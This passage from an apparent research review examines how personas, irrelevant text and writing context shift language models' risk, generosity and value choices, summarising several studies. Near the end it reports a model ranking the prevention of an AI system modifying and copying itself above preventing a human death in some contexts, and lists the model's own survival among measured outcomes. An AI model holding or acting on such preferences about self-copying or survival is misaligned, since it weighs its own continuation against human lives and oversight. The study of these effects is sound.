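These averages overstate incoherence because many of the scenarios change something relevant. In one example, GPT-4.1 agreed that it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, and chose to do so in a self-driving car scenario. It refused when the car would have to kill two people to save five. Gu and colleagues count this as a deviation from utilitarianism, but someone who gives extra weight to harm they personally cause could accept the first sacrifice and reject the second without contradiction.

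In another example, the model chose a different dating partner after reading a list of other people's choices, but those choices could be useful information about the candidates. Some scenarios don't test the stated principle. In one, the model agreed that pay should depend on contribution, and then had to guess why an employee who contributed less wanted equal bonuses. It attributed a selfish motive to a colleague and an honourable one to itself. That may be self-serving, but either answer is compatible with the principle.

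In the most convincing example, only the names change. Given the same options for income and looks, GPT-4.1 chose the more attractive partner when it played Peter and the higher earner when it played Kate. Its explanation for Kate's choice mentioned compatibility and financial stability but not gender. Even here, the model may have been following an instruction to answer as a typical woman would.

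Chance also raises the average, because an absolute difference can't be negative. If a model answered every question at random, with ten answers to the general question and ten to the scenarios, the expected deviation would be about 0.18 even though context had no effect. The models' answers were probably less random than this, so chance should have contributed less.

Gu and colleagues also report the Kullback-Leibler divergence, and take GPT-4.1's higher value as a sign that context changes its internal reasoning more deeply. But they calculate the divergence from the same two shares of answers as their first measure, so it gives no evidence about what happens inside the model. It does give more weight to departures from a near-unanimous answer.

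### Irrelevant text and one-sentence cues

Text irrelevant to a decision is a cleaner test, since a coherent chooser should ignore it. The available experiments mostly concern moral judgements. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026), irrelevant passages with negative content made Qwen-3-4B call other people's behaviour wrong more often, by over 20% on average. The increase was over 15% when compared with neutral passages, so even neutral text probably had some effect.

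*Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues, 2026) asked five model families to make moral choices, such as which of two groups of people to save. It added cues, most of them a single sentence, that favoured one group or the other. The cues moved choice rates by 12 to 18 percentage points on average, while repeating the original prompts moved them by 1 to 3 points. Most of these cues carry some information, such as the user's preference or a survey result, so a coherent model could give them some weight.

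Blandfort and colleagues also compared the cues with irrelevant sentences that had similar grammar. The shifts persisted in this comparison, which suggests that they came from the cues' content and not merely from the extra text.

In the choices about saving lives, reasoning weakened the effect of appeals to the user's feelings or preferences, but more than tripled the effect of three example answers that favoured one group. In their written reasoning, the models often treated the examples as evidence of a hidden rule for the task and tried to follow it, which may explain the larger effect.

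## Assigned personas and their effect on risk, patience and generosity

A persona is an instruction to a model to act as a particular kind of person or agent when it makes choices. Developers usually put it in the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation. If a persona changes a model's choice, whether the change counts against the model depends on what the persona says about that choice.

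- A stated trait names the economic attitude itself, as in "you are risk-seeking". A shift under this persona is obedience.
- A demographic or occupational persona names a group, such as retirees or mathematicians, but not what the person wants. If the model's choices change, it has drawn an inference about the group, which may be accurate or a stereotype.
- An irrelevant persona adds a detail that has no bearing on the choice, as in "you are punctual" before a choice between two funds. A coherent chooser would pick the same fund with or without the detail, so a shift violates invariance.

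The same words can be relevant to one choice and irrelevant to another. A persona's punctuality matters when the model chooses which train to book, but not when it chooses an investment fund. Many personas also combine several types of information. "You are a cautious retired teacher" gives a trait, an age group and an occupation, so an experimenter who sees the model take less risk can't tell which of them caused it.

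### Stated risk attitudes

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had language models play companies racing to develop AI. In each round, a company chooses Safe, which moves it forward by 1, or Unsafe, which moves it forward by 1.5 and pays more immediately. The race lasts at least five rounds and then ends at random. The company in the lead at the end wins a prize of 100, but may lose everything it has earned. The probability of this loss is the race's maximum risk (10%, 60% or 90%) times the share of rounds in which the leader chose Unsafe. For example, if the maximum risk is 60%, a leader that chose Unsafe in half the rounds has a 30% chance of ending with nothing.

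The prompt could give the company's executive one of six risk attitudes. Moving from the most cautious to the most risk-seeking attitude raised the share of Unsafe choices in all seven models tested this way. The increase was 50.5 percentage points for GPT-5-nano, 61.3 for Claude Sonnet 5, 81.6 for Claude Opus 5 and 98.3 for GPT-5.6 Terra.

These models followed the instruction, but it affected them very differently. The table shows how often two of them chose Unsafe in races with three to five players, averaged over position in the race.

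| Executive's stated risk attitude | GPT-5-nano | GPT-5.4-nano |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 84% |
| Two most cautious levels | 7% | 3% |
| Two middle levels | 38% | 95% |
| Two most risk-seeking levels | 58% | 99% |

GPT-5-nano took fewer risks when told to be risk-seeking than GPT-5.4-nano did with no persona. A risk persona therefore shifts a model's choices in the expected direction but does not by itself determine how much risk the model takes.

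The effect may also come partly from the names of the options, Safe and Unsafe, since a model could match "risk-seeking" to "Unsafe" without weighing the payoffs. Pham and colleagues tested how well an older and smaller model, Qwen2.5 (7B), understood the game. It recalled the rules in 97% of questions but updated the state of the race correctly in only 22%. They did not publish the same test for the models in the persona experiment, and they describe all their findings as exploratory.

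In the study's human comparison, 341 people chose between real gambles, which measured their risk attitude, before playing a two-player version of the race. Their measured risk attitude was almost unrelated to how often they later chose Unsafe (a correlation of −0.015). A researcher who used personas to represent cautious and bold people would instead conclude that risk attitude almost determines play. A single gamble task measures risk attitude imprecisely, which would weaken any correlation, but the difference between the personas and the people is still very large.

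A foraging task gives similar evidence without such suggestive labels. In *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?*, Okada, Garg and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.3 (70B) choose among nine numbered locations. Higher-numbered locations offered more food but a greater risk of attack by a predator, which the model had to learn from experience. Its average location was 4.26 without a persona, 3.11 with a risk-averse one, 4.45 with a neutral one and 7.18 with a risk-seeking one. People averaged 4.94. The model earned less with the risk-averse persona (7.70 per trial) than without a persona (11.62). Okada and colleagues picked these three personas from eight because they produced clearly different behaviour, so a typical risk persona probably has a smaller effect.

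### Selfish and unselfish players in trust games

Stated traits also change how generous models are. *Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning* (Ou, Eikmans and colleagues, 2025) tested the public chatbots ChatGPT-4, Claude and Bard between November 2023 and January 2024. All three are long out of date, but the design shows how a model can interpret "selfish".

In the trust game, a sender and a receiver each start with 12 points. The sender gives the receiver 0, 4, 8 or 12 points, which are tripled, and the receiver may return any part of their new total. The chatbots played both roles, first without a persona and then as selfish or unselfish individuals. Ou and colleagues compared them with 82 women from an earlier experiment, and identified the more selfish and more generous women by how they divided money with a stranger in another task. The table gives the average share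 sent or returned in a single-round game. Some of the figures are calculated from the percentage differences that Ou and colleagues report.

| Player | Sent, selfish | Sent, unselfish | Returned, no persona | Returned, selfish | Returned, unselfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bard | 49% | 66% | 27% | 17% | 37% |
| ChatGPT-4 | 23% | 73% | 32% | 7% | 50% |
| Claude | 20% | 87% | 23% | 0% | 38% |
| People | 49% | 66% | 17% | 18% | 20% |

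Without a persona, all three chatbots sent about half their points, as people did. Assigning personas changed behaviour 2 to 2.5 times as much as switching chatbots did.

The amount returned in a single round measures selfishness better than the amount sent. Returning points only reduces the receiver's total, but a selfish sender who expects a generous partner can profit by sending them. Only Claude played a purely selfish receiver by this measure. Bard's "selfish" receiver returned 17%, the same as the average person.

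As in the race, the chatbots in the table exaggerate the difference between selfish and generous people. Selfish and generous people returned nearly the same share (18% and 20%), while each chatbot returned at least 20 percentage points more under the unselfish persona than under the selfish one.

Claude's selfish sender also behaved inconsistently across versions of the game. It sent 20% in the single-round game and 66% in the first round of a six-round game, which could be a selfish attempt to build trust for later rounds. But it sent only 18% when the six-round game could end early on the roll of a die, although a selfish player would still have had reason to build trust. Some of this variation may be noise, because the chatbots played 5 to 30 games in a single reply and the games were not independent.

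### Demographic groups and occupations

When a persona names only a group, the model has to infer the preference. Wang and colleagues gave 14 such personas to the four conversational models they also used to test answer format. Eight were the demographic personas from the 2023 experiment on GPT-3.5, and the other six were occupations.

In the behavioural games, a persona significantly changed a model's average decision in 100 of 280 comparisons (35.7%). The share was 48.3% for occupations and 26.3% for other personas. Each comparison is between one model's average decision in one game with a given persona and its average without a persona. Like the sensitivity scores for answer format, these percentages measure how often the average shifted significantly, not how many individual decisions changed or how large the changes were.

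None of the 112 comparisons of the CCEI showed a significant change, which agrees with the 2023 result. Preferences may still have changed, because a model can be consistent within each role but have different preferences across roles, as it can with two wordings of a prompt.

The effect depended heavily on the game. Personas had a significant effect in 12.5% of comparisons for contributions to a public good, but in 51.8% for the lowest offer a responder would accept. The second figure may be higher partly because GPT-4o set its minimum at $1 in every run without a persona, so even a tiny change counts as significant. The gap between occupations and other personas is also hard to interpret, because the occupational prompts listed the job's tasks and so contained more text and information than "act as a male decision maker".

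When adding a persona changes a model's answers, the change may not reflect the group the persona describes. Wang and colleagues cite research in which male and female personas moved answers in the same direction, which suggests that the model reacted to having a persona at all. Ou and colleagues describe a similar case, in which other researchers gave ChatGPT-4 detailed demographic profiles. The median amount it sent in the trust game was 70%, close to what it sent with an unselfish persona and well above the 50% it sent with no persona. To isolate the effect of a group, an experimenter can compare two groups directly or add a neutral description of the same length, as Pham and colleagues did in the race.

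Some inferences from group membership do match human data. *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs* (2025) described a person to the model and asked whether that person was risk-loving, risk-neutral or risk-averse as an investor. The model labelled older people risk-averse more often, and surveys also find that willingness to take risks falls with age. This match is a success for a researcher simulating a population, but an adviser serving a particular 70-year-old should replace the guess with the client's own answers.

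Another reason to doubt such guesses, according to Wang and colleagues, is that people seldom state their demographic group when they write, so most text that mentions a group comes from outsiders. A retiree persona may therefore reproduce what outsiders think of retirees better than what retirees choose.

### Rich and poor gamblers

Dubedy (2026), in *Persona-Conditioned Risk Behavior in Large Language Models*, gave GPT-4.1 a rich, a middle-income or a poor persona and had it play three simulated slot machines. In each round, the model placed a bet or stopped, for at most 50 rounds. A win doubled the stake. The first machine paid out half the time. The second paid out 35% of the time, so each dollar bet on it lost 30 cents on average. The third started with a 40% chance of paying out, which rose after losses. Each persona played 150 sessions.

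| Persona | Starting balance | Stated goal | Mean rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rich | $10,000 | Preserve wealth and avoid unnecessary risk | 1.1 |
| Middle-income | $500 | Grow steadily while managing risk | 7.8 |
| Poor | $50 | Take calculated risks to improve finances | 37.4 |

Every session with the poor persona was longer than the longest one with the rich persona. The difference is even larger in the counts of rounds and bets, which include the round in which the model stops. The rich persona apparently placed only 16 bets in 150 sessions, at about $100 each. The poor persona seems to have stopped by choice in only about five sessions, and the others probably ended at the 50-round limit or when the money ran out.

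Dubedy interprets the pattern as evidence for prospect theory, in which people take risks to escape a loss. But the experiment doesn't test wealth alone, because the rich persona was also told to avoid unnecessary risk and the poor one to take risks. A model that followed these instructions and ignored the balance would produce the same ordering. The study therefore belongs mainly with the tests of stated traits.

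Dubedy acknowledges that the prompts set different goals, but argues that the goals don't fully explain how the personas played, since "calculated risks" does not dictate how long to play. That is true, but the race showed that models differ greatly in how far they take such an instruction. It is also unclear whether the poor persona faced a loss, since it began with $50 and had lost nothing. A better test would pair each of the three balances with each of the three goals. If the rich persona also played for dozens of rounds when given the poor persona's goal, the goal would be the cause.

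Whatever caused it, the behaviour barely changed with experience. The poor persona's rating of the risk had almost no correlation (0.03) with the number of rounds it had played. It also kept betting on the machine that lost 30 cents per dollar, a loss that a gambler taking calculated risks would have noticed.

### The neutrality gap

Most evidence on deliberately irrelevant personas comes from tasks with correct answers. *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that adding names or favourite colours to a persona lowered performance by up to 30 percentage points. For economic preferences, it is more informative to give the model a trait that looks relevant and observe a choice that the trait should not affect.

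*Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests personas with pairs of traits, such as a preference for high or low risk. The model chooses between a vivid tangerine phone case and a muted grey one that are otherwise equal. Separately, it chooses between sales regions with variable or stable sales, where the risk attitude should matter.

A shift in the phone-case choice is not automatically an error. If the prompt doesn't mention colour, the model may infer that risk-takers like bright things, just as it may infer that older people are cautious. Ren and colleagues therefore compared three versions of each persona:

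- The bare version states only the risk attitude.
- The directional version adds a definite colour preference, such as a strong liking for muted finishes.
- The neutral version adds that the user has no consistent preference about colour.

In the last two versions, the prompt determines the choice, leaving no role for the risk attitude. Neutrality requires only that the probabilities of choosing each case stay the same when the risk attitude changes. It doesn't require choosing each case half the time, since a user without a colour preference might always take the first one in the drawer.

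The measure of sensitivity is the total variation distance between the model's choices under the two attitudes. With two options, it is simply

S = |P(tangerine, risk-seeking) − P(tangerine, cautious)|

If a model picks the tangerine case 70% of the time when assigned a risk-seeking persona and 40% when assigned a cautious one, S is 0.30. Ren and colleagues computed S separately for each option order and set of answer labels, then averaged the results so that opposite shifts could not cancel. They counted a case as sensitive if S exceeded 0.15.

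A model could pass this test by ignoring personas altogether, so the researchers also checked that it followed stated colour preferences and that the risk attitude kept at least 90% of its normal effect on risky choices.

Ren and colleagues tested five open-weight models with 24 to 32 billion parameters on 477 cases. At most 3.6% of cases were sensitive in any model when the persona had a definite preference, compared with 37.7% to 76.3% when it had none. They call this difference the neutrality gap. It also appeared in 160 newly written questions, where 51% to 81% were sensitive when the persona was neutral and at most 1 in 320 comparisons was sensitive when it had a stated preference. Eight commercial and open models, including GPT-5.5, which they accessed only through developers' interfaces, showed shifts of this kind with the bare persona.

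The 477 cases are not fully independent, because they reuse 40 question texts with different settings. The new questions are better evidence that the result doesn't depend on a few particular wordings. When the prompt included a statement of indifference, choices almost always shifted in the same direction as with the persona alone, so the statement had not removed the original association.

The problem extended beyond bright colours and bold personas, as a persona's patience also affected choices between kinds of sound feedback and between horizontal and vertical layouts. When the choice was between equally saturated red and blue, however, two models hardly reacted, while two others still shifted on more than four-fifths of the questions.

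Conversely, telling a model that the user liked muted colours weakened the effect of the risk attitude on choices between the sales regions. For Qwen3 (32B), the effect fell to 82% of its normal size. This is close to a test of an irrelevant persona, since a taste in colours made the model take fewer risks.

### When a brochure colour changes an investment

The colour of a phone case has no financial consequences, so Ren and colleagues tested 60 choices between two investment funds. The prompt said that the user had no colour preference and that the brochure colours were random. They measured the persona's effect as the difference between how often a risk-seeking investor persona and a cautious one chose the more volatile fund.

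That difference averaged 95.0 percentage points when the volatile fund had a vivid brochure and the stable one a muted brochure, and 69.5 points when the colours were swapped. The 25.5-point gap is an average over five models, two of which showed no gap or a slightly negative one, so the gap in the other three must have averaged about 40 points or more.

Misunderstanding doesn't explain the result. The models identified the more volatile fund in 99% of cases. Qwen3 (32B) and Gemma 2 (27B) correctly reported at least 97% of the time that the user had no colour preference, yet both had large gaps. Large gaps also remained after an explicit instruction to ignore the colours. Asking the model to repeat its persona, a common check in such experiments, would not have revealed the problem.

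Counterbalancing the colours removes the average advantage of one pairing over the other, as it does for option order. But on four of the five models, the effect of the risk attitude, averaged over both pairings, was less than 90% of its size without colours. The labels made these models look less responsive to the persona than they were, much as position bias makes a model look closer to indifferent.

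### Why stating indifference fails

A plausible explanation is that a definite preference, such as "strongly prefers muted colours", adds a large amount to one option's log-odds in the choice rule with a position term, while a neutral statement adds roughly zero. Ren and colleagues measured additions of 6.2 to 37.1 for definite preferences in the questions about colour and risk. When the statement is neutral, the risk attitude, whose effect they put at between 2.95 and 9.85, decides the choice.

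They tested this by intervening in the models' attention, the process by which a model draws on earlier parts of a text. Preventing the models from drawing on the persona's risk attitude or patience while comparing the options reduced the unwanted shifts in choices of colour, sound and layout by 72% to 88% overall, depending on the model. But the models need the same attention to apply the trait where it is relevant. Blocking the 20% of attention components that contributed most cut the average shift from 0.328 to 0.096, but also roughly halved the persona's intended effect.

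Rewording the neutral statement, telling the model to keep unrelated preferences fixed, or adding a detailed life story did not reliably remove the shifts either. Giving the model a default option helped in most tasks, but only because it replaced indifference with a preference. *A Financial Brain Scan of the LLM* (2025) also found that a prompt for risk aversion activates concepts unrelated to risk, and that it is hard to produce small, gradual changes in behaviour with prompts.

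### Patience

Evidence on how personas affect patience is thin. Rios-Sialer and colleagues gave two models from one family the persona of a heroin user, who would be expected to prefer immediate rewards. The persona made the 4-billion-parameter model more impulsive. It made the 8-billion-parameter model less impulsive when that model reasoned before answering, apparently because the model drew on stories of recovery. Two small models can't establish a pattern, but they show that the same group label may shift different models' preferences in opposite directions.

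Any chooser, patient or impatient, should wait more often when the reward for waiting is larger and less often when the delay is longer. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) reports that most models, including several that reason before answering, did not show this pattern consistently even without a persona. If a model's choices between sooner and later rewards don't follow from any sensible discount rate, a change in those choices under a persona can't be read as a change in that rate.

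Leaving out the persona doesn't solve this, since the model may supply one. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025) reproduces an exchange in which a chatbot chose repeatedly between 20 cents in four weeks and an earlier payment that fell step by step from 20 cents to 13. When asked how it knew its answer, it replied that it had no preferences of its own and had estimated where a typical person would switch to the later payment. Such explanations are unreliable evidence of how a model reached an answer. But a model can easily take a question copied from a psychology experiment as a request to imitate the subjects, and the result would then describe an imagined person's patience.

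### Persona effects under another model or wording

*How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a developer who has measured a persona's effect can reuse the result after changing the model or rewriting the prompt. The study covered 57 attributes and seven pairs of open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using questions about opinions, decisions and social judgements. For each attribute, the researchers measured how much the log-odds gap between two answers shifted when only that attribute changed, for example from low to high risk tolerance.

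Zhou and colleagues compared models before and after the training that turns them into assistants. In most models, this training strengthened persona effects overall, but unevenly. In OLMo 3, it strengthened most effects but weakened the effect of gender. They then used the pattern of changes in one model to predict the changes in another, allowing for a difference in overall strength. In 40 of 42 cases, this prediction was less accurate than assuming that training had scaled every persona effect by the same factor.

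Rewording the prompt caused a similar problem. In all six models tested, not counting their untrained versions, persona effects estimated under the old wording predicted answers to new questions less accurately than effects estimated again under the new wording. Changing only the worked examples in the prompt worsened the predictions less. The study covers small models and few of its questions concern money, so it doesn't show how much an agent's spending would change. But it suggests that even a modest rewording is a reason to repeat the test.

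### Agents that always have a role

Most laboratory studies compare models that have a persona with models that have none. A business agent's system prompt always gives it a role, so the business needs to know whether two descriptions of the same job lead to the same decisions.

An operator who assigns a model a trait such as caution wants it to affect the model's choices, but can't tell from the label how strong the effect will be. "Be cautious with the client's money" could lead two models to choose very different portfolios. A numerical limit, such as a maximum share in volatile funds, leaves less to interpretation, and the operator can check whether the agent stays within it.

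Language models can infer a budget from a job title or client type. In the hotel experiment from *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, a business persona made all the tested models willing to pay substantially more for better rooms, while a student persona generally made them willing to pay less. A company that describes its booking agent as serving business travellers could therefore pay more for the same trip, even if its travel policy hasn't changed. The agent has less need to infer a budget if the prompt states one.

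A system prompt often includes a name, a tone of voice and a description of the brand. These irrelevant details are the easiest to overlook because the operator doesn't expect them to affect spending. Ren and colleagues' results suggest that telling the agent to disregard them may not be enough, and that adding a definite preference to suppress one side effect can weaken the intended behaviour. The operator can test whether such details matter by changing the name, tone and brand colours one at a time, with the budget and risk limits fixed, and checking whether the agent still makes the same purchases.

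## The task surrounding the choice

An agent often makes an economic choice as part of a larger task, such as writing an article or making a purchase. This task is the deployment context of the choice. Unlike a persona, it doesn't tell the model who to act as. Most laboratory studies present the choice on its own, so their results apply to working agents only if the task doesn't change the choice.

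### Utilities fitted to 500 outcomes

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, argue that language models have coherent value systems, and that larger models have more coherent ones. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as receiving a kayak, a fall in global poverty or an asteroid impact. They showed 23 models two events at a time and asked each one which state of the world it would prefer. The model had to reply "A" or "B". The researchers presented each pair in both orders and usually repeated each prompt ten times.

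They fitted utilities to the answers with a Thurstonian model, which treats the utility of each outcome as a random draw from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The probability of choosing x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ)/√(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ is the cumulative distribution of a standard normal variable. If the means differ by 1 and both variances are 1, the model picks the better outcome 76% of the time. The rule works much like the softmax formula for two options, with normal errors and a separate amount of noise for each outcome.

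The fitted utilities predicted choices not used in the fit, and the predictions were more accurate for larger models. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes violated transitivity.

Mazeika and colleagues tested whether the utilities depended on the prompt by translating the questions into six other languages, changing the punctuation and spelling, rewording the question and replacing the labels A and B with pairs such as Red and Blue. They also placed the question after long, unrelated logs of software work. For GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, the two models whose results they show, the utilities under each variation correlated strongly with the originals.

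Cedro and colleagues, by contrast, found that translation could multiply a model's price for an hour of waiting several times. The two results are compatible because a correlation across outcomes as different as a kayak and an asteroid impact mostly reflects the large differences between them. It would barely change if the model's valuation of one modest item doubled.

### Order effects as a sign of indifference

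Even large models sometimes gave the same letter in both orders of the options. When GPT-4o had no clear preference, it tended to answer A, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer B. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as a way of expressing indifference when the prompt doesn't allow another. Their evidence is that the utilities fit better when the answers are averaged over both orders, which turns "always A" into an even split.

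But the choice rule with a position term predicts the same improvement. Averaging removes much of the distortion that position causes, whether the model is indifferent or has a preference that position overrides. Both cases occurred in the shopping experiments.

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, added indifference as an answer option. They report that high-level findings of Mazeika and colleagues do not replicate with this option. If so, some of the fitted preferences may come from forcing the model to choose between outcomes it would otherwise have rated equal.

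### One question in five writing tasks

None of these checks changed the purpose of the answer. The software logs came before the question but were unrelated to it. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) varied the purpose in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*. They asked five models each question by itself (the neutral context) and as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, and collected over 1.2 million choices.

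Each prompt in a writing context opened with a line such as "You are writing a reddit post." It then presented the two options and ended with an instruction to complete the writing task and state a choice. The model could write up to 768 tokens before giving its answer.

In the first experiment, models compared 15 countries on six questions. Four were subjective, such as which country has better "vibes" or a more interesting culture. The other two were which country is more democratic and which has a higher life expectancy. Every model compared all 105 pairs of countries on each question, 20 times in each order and each context.

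To compare two contexts, the researchers counted how often each country won within each pair, then combined the 105 sets of counts in a Cochran-Mantel-Haenszel test. This test is designed to detect a consistent difference across the pairs, so shifts in opposite directions can cancel out. They used only choices that stayed the same when the order was reversed, about 80% of the total.

Five models, six questions and ten pairs of contexts gave 300 tests. The difference was significant in 111 of them (37%), whereas chance alone would produce about 15. The first column of the table breaks this number down by model. The other two columns come from the second experiment, which compared 50 outcomes.

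| Model | Significant country tests (of 60) | Outcomes that changed rank between contexts | Median change in exchange rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 15 | 44% | 1.69× |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 22 | 60% | 2.15× |
| Qwen3 (30B) | 21 | 70% | 2.33× |
| Mistral Small 4 | 20 | 60% | 2.49× |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33 | 70% | 3.68× |

Like the sensitivity scores for answer format, a count of significant tests is a poor measure of the size of the shifts. Claude's answers on life expectancy differed significantly in 6 of the 10 pairs of contexts. Yet leaving aside choices that depended on order, Claude chose the same country every time in all five contexts for 104 of the 105 pairs of countries, so all six significant results must come from the remaining pair, Saudi Arabia and the United States.

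### Comparison with paraphrase and temperature

Trhlik and colleagues repeated the country experiment on Llama 3.3 (70B) with reworded prompts and with five other temperatures. Rewording the prompt produced a significant difference in 3 of 30 tests (10%), and changing the temperature did so in 8 of 150 (5%), about as many as chance would produce. Changing the context had produced a significant difference in 22 of 60 tests (37%).

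The size of the effect is easier to see in the gap in rank between richer and poorer countries. An earlier audit by Kerche and colleagues concluded that ChatGPT systematically favours the Global North. Trhlik and colleagues measured this as the average rank of the eight Southern countries minus that of the seven Northern ones. A gap of 0 means the model favours neither group, and 7.5 means it ranks every Northern country above every Southern one. The table shows the gap on the four subjective questions.

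| Context | Original wording | Reworded prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 2.68 | 2.41 |
| News article | 2.61 | 2.75 |
| Reddit post | 2.21 | 2.21 |
| School essay | 2.21 | 2.21 |
| Video script | 0.67 | 1.00 |

Rewording moved the gap by at most 0.33, while the contexts differed by up to 2.01, mostly because of the video script. The other four contexts were within about half a place of one another, which is not much more than the effect of rewording. Rewording also reversed the order of the neutral and news contexts.

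The paraphrases were also mild. Each prompt had only one, which replaced a few words with near-synonyms, such as "composing" a Reddit post instead of "writing" one. Cedro and colleagues' first-person rewording, which changed one model's price sixfold, was a larger edit. The experiment therefore shows that, in one model, context matters more than small changes of wording, but not that it matters more than paraphrase in general.

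Written reasoning did not cause the shifts. When Llama 3.3 (70B) had to answer immediately, the number of significant tests rose from 22 to 41 of 60. But the gap differed less between the neutral context and the video script, by 0.97 instead of 2.01. The immediate answers depended less often on option order, which left more usable data and made small shifts easier to detect.

### How a ranking can survive while trade-offs change

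The second experiment covered 50 outcomes about human life, money, animals, the powers of AI systems, the model's own survival and world events. Trhlik and colleagues fitted a separate set of utilities for each context. The rankings from pairs of contexts had an average correlation of 0.96, so the broad order stayed much the same. For instance, models ranked nuclear war near the bottom in every context.

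With 50 outcomes this varied, many can move a few places in the ranking without much effect on the correlation, and 60.8% of outcomes did change rank significantly between at least two contexts. If Trhlik and colleagues had relied on correlations alone, as the earlier robustness checks did, they would have found the utilities robust to context too.

Even an identical ranking can hide a change in trade-offs. An exchange rate is the amount of one good that a chooser values as much as a given amount of another. Mazeika and colleagues estimated these rates by fitting a curve to the utility of N units of each good X:

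U(N) = a ln(N) + b

The constants a and b differ between goods. By this method, GPT-4o traded roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan.

Suppose that, in one context, a model's utility is ln(N) + 2 for N concert tickets and ln(N) + 1 for N restaurant meals. One ticket then has a utility of 2, the same as about 2.7 meals. In another context, the utility of N tickets is ln(N) + 3 and the utility of meals stays the same, so one ticket is worth about 7.4 meals. The model ranks one ticket above one meal in both contexts, but if someone offers five meals for the ticket, it should accept in the first context and refuse in the second.

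A shopping agent that prefers one brand at equal prices in every context may still choose differently between contexts when that brand costs more. If it would pay a 5% premium for the brand when answering a direct request and 12% when writing a buying guide, then at an 8% premium it would choose the brand only when writing the guide.

### The factor of 2.47

Trhlik and colleagues calculated exchange rates differently. They set the utility of "no change" to zero and divided the utility of one outcome by that of another, ignoring signs. For each pair of outcomes, they then divided the largest ratio across the five contexts by the smallest. The first table in this section lists the median result for each model, and the five medians average 2.47. That average reflects only the two most extreme contexts for each pair of outcomes. Across all pairs of contexts, the typical change is 1.55.

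These ratios compare utilities, not quantities of goods. In the example with tickets and meals, the ratio of utilities rises by a factor of 1.5, from 2 to 3, but the number of meals worth as much as one ticket rises by a factor of 2.7. Trhlik and colleagues report that the ratio between the utilities of saving a life and receiving a large sum changes by a factor of about 1.9, and conclude that the monetary value of a life can nearly double. That follows only if utility rises in proportion to money. If each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before, the sum worth as much as a life could change by much more.

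The ratios can also exaggerate the effect of context:

- The largest ratio divided by the smallest can never be less than 1, so random error pushes it up. If every utility had an independent random error of 5%, five contexts would differ by a factor of about 1.18 even if context had no effect.
- A ratio becomes very large when the utility in the denominator is close to zero. This probably explains the most extreme cases, such as the 5% of Mistral's pairs that changed by a factor of more than 155.
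- All the ratios depend on "no change". If a model dislikes the status quo more in one context, every other utility rises by the same amount there. Utilities of 4 and 2 might become 5 and 3, and the ratio would fall from 2 to 1.67 although the model's preference between those two outcomes hadn't changed. Mistral did rank "no change" much lower in Reddit posts.

The paraphrase and temperature comparisons covered only the country questions, so nobody knows how much rewording alone would change these ratios. When the researchers repeated the second experiment on Qwen3 (30B) without written reasoning, the median change fell from 2.33 to 1.36. (Their comparison uses 2.47 instead of 2.33, but 2.47 is the average for all five models.) Much of the instability therefore depends on the model writing in the assigned genre before it chooses. An agent that drafts a report before placing an order also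 writes before it chooses, unlike one that replies with a product code.

There is good evidence that exchange rates change with context, but 2.47 is an uncertain estimate of how much. Some changes are easier to interpret because they reverse a ranking. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote school essays, it ranked preventing an AI system from modifying and copying itself above preventing one death, for deaths in six of the seven world regions. It did so for two regions when it wrote video scripts, and for none in the other three contexts.

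### Shifts that an audience could justify

A writer may reasonably choose differently for a news article and a Reddit post. Someone scripting a travel video about countries with good "vibes" might pick Brazil over Switzerland because it would make a livelier video. The closing lines of the prompts encouraged such differences. In the reworded versions, the Reddit prompt ended with an instruction to make a case, while the school prompt ended with an instruction to examine both countries. Trhlik and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether the model's preferences changed or only its guess about what the user expects, but they argue that the measured preferences depend on context either way.

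This is correct for predicting what a model will do, but it leaves open whether the model has violated invariance. A model with fixed preferences would show some of these shifts if it adapted its writing to different readers. Researchers expect such shifts when they assign an explicit role, so *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) fits separate utilities for each persona. A prompt's genre may also imply a role without stating it.

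The audience has less influence when a question has a known answer. A country's life expectancy doesn't depend on whether the task is an essay or a video, and Claude's answers on this question were almost perfectly stable. Likewise, a chooser who wants money should prefer larger gains and smaller debts in every context. Llama 3.3 (70B) ranked the 11 money outcomes in nearly the same order in all contexts, with correlations of at least 0.99. Claude's lowest correlation was 0.60, because it ranked debts much higher when it wrote Reddit posts. It may have chosen debts for comic effect, but a purchasing agent that did the same would harm its user.

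*Incoherent Values?* (2026) builds tests from graded series of this kind and keeps a series only if a judge model ranks at least 95% of its pairs correctly. Running such series in several contexts would separate errors from legitimate changes of taste, because no audience could justify reversing the order.

Elsewhere, instability may even be a good sign. Qwen3 ranked 14 outcomes about human life, which were preventing one death or adding one healthy year of life in each of seven regions. Its rankings in the two least similar contexts had a correlation of only 0.42. A model that valued people equally everywhere would have no reason to rank one region above another, so its order under forced choice would depend on chance or on slight associations with the genre. Letting models express indifference, as Khan and colleagues did, would help here too.

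Other studies also find that context affects judgements, though they change more than just the genre. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) found that details about consequences, emotions or relationships made most models 5 to 15 percentage points more likely to choose an action that broke a moral rule. Such details can be good reasons to change one's mind. Trhlik and colleagues also cite Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which reports that the model's pairwise preferences shifted with who asked and how.

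### From countries and outcomes to prices and budgets

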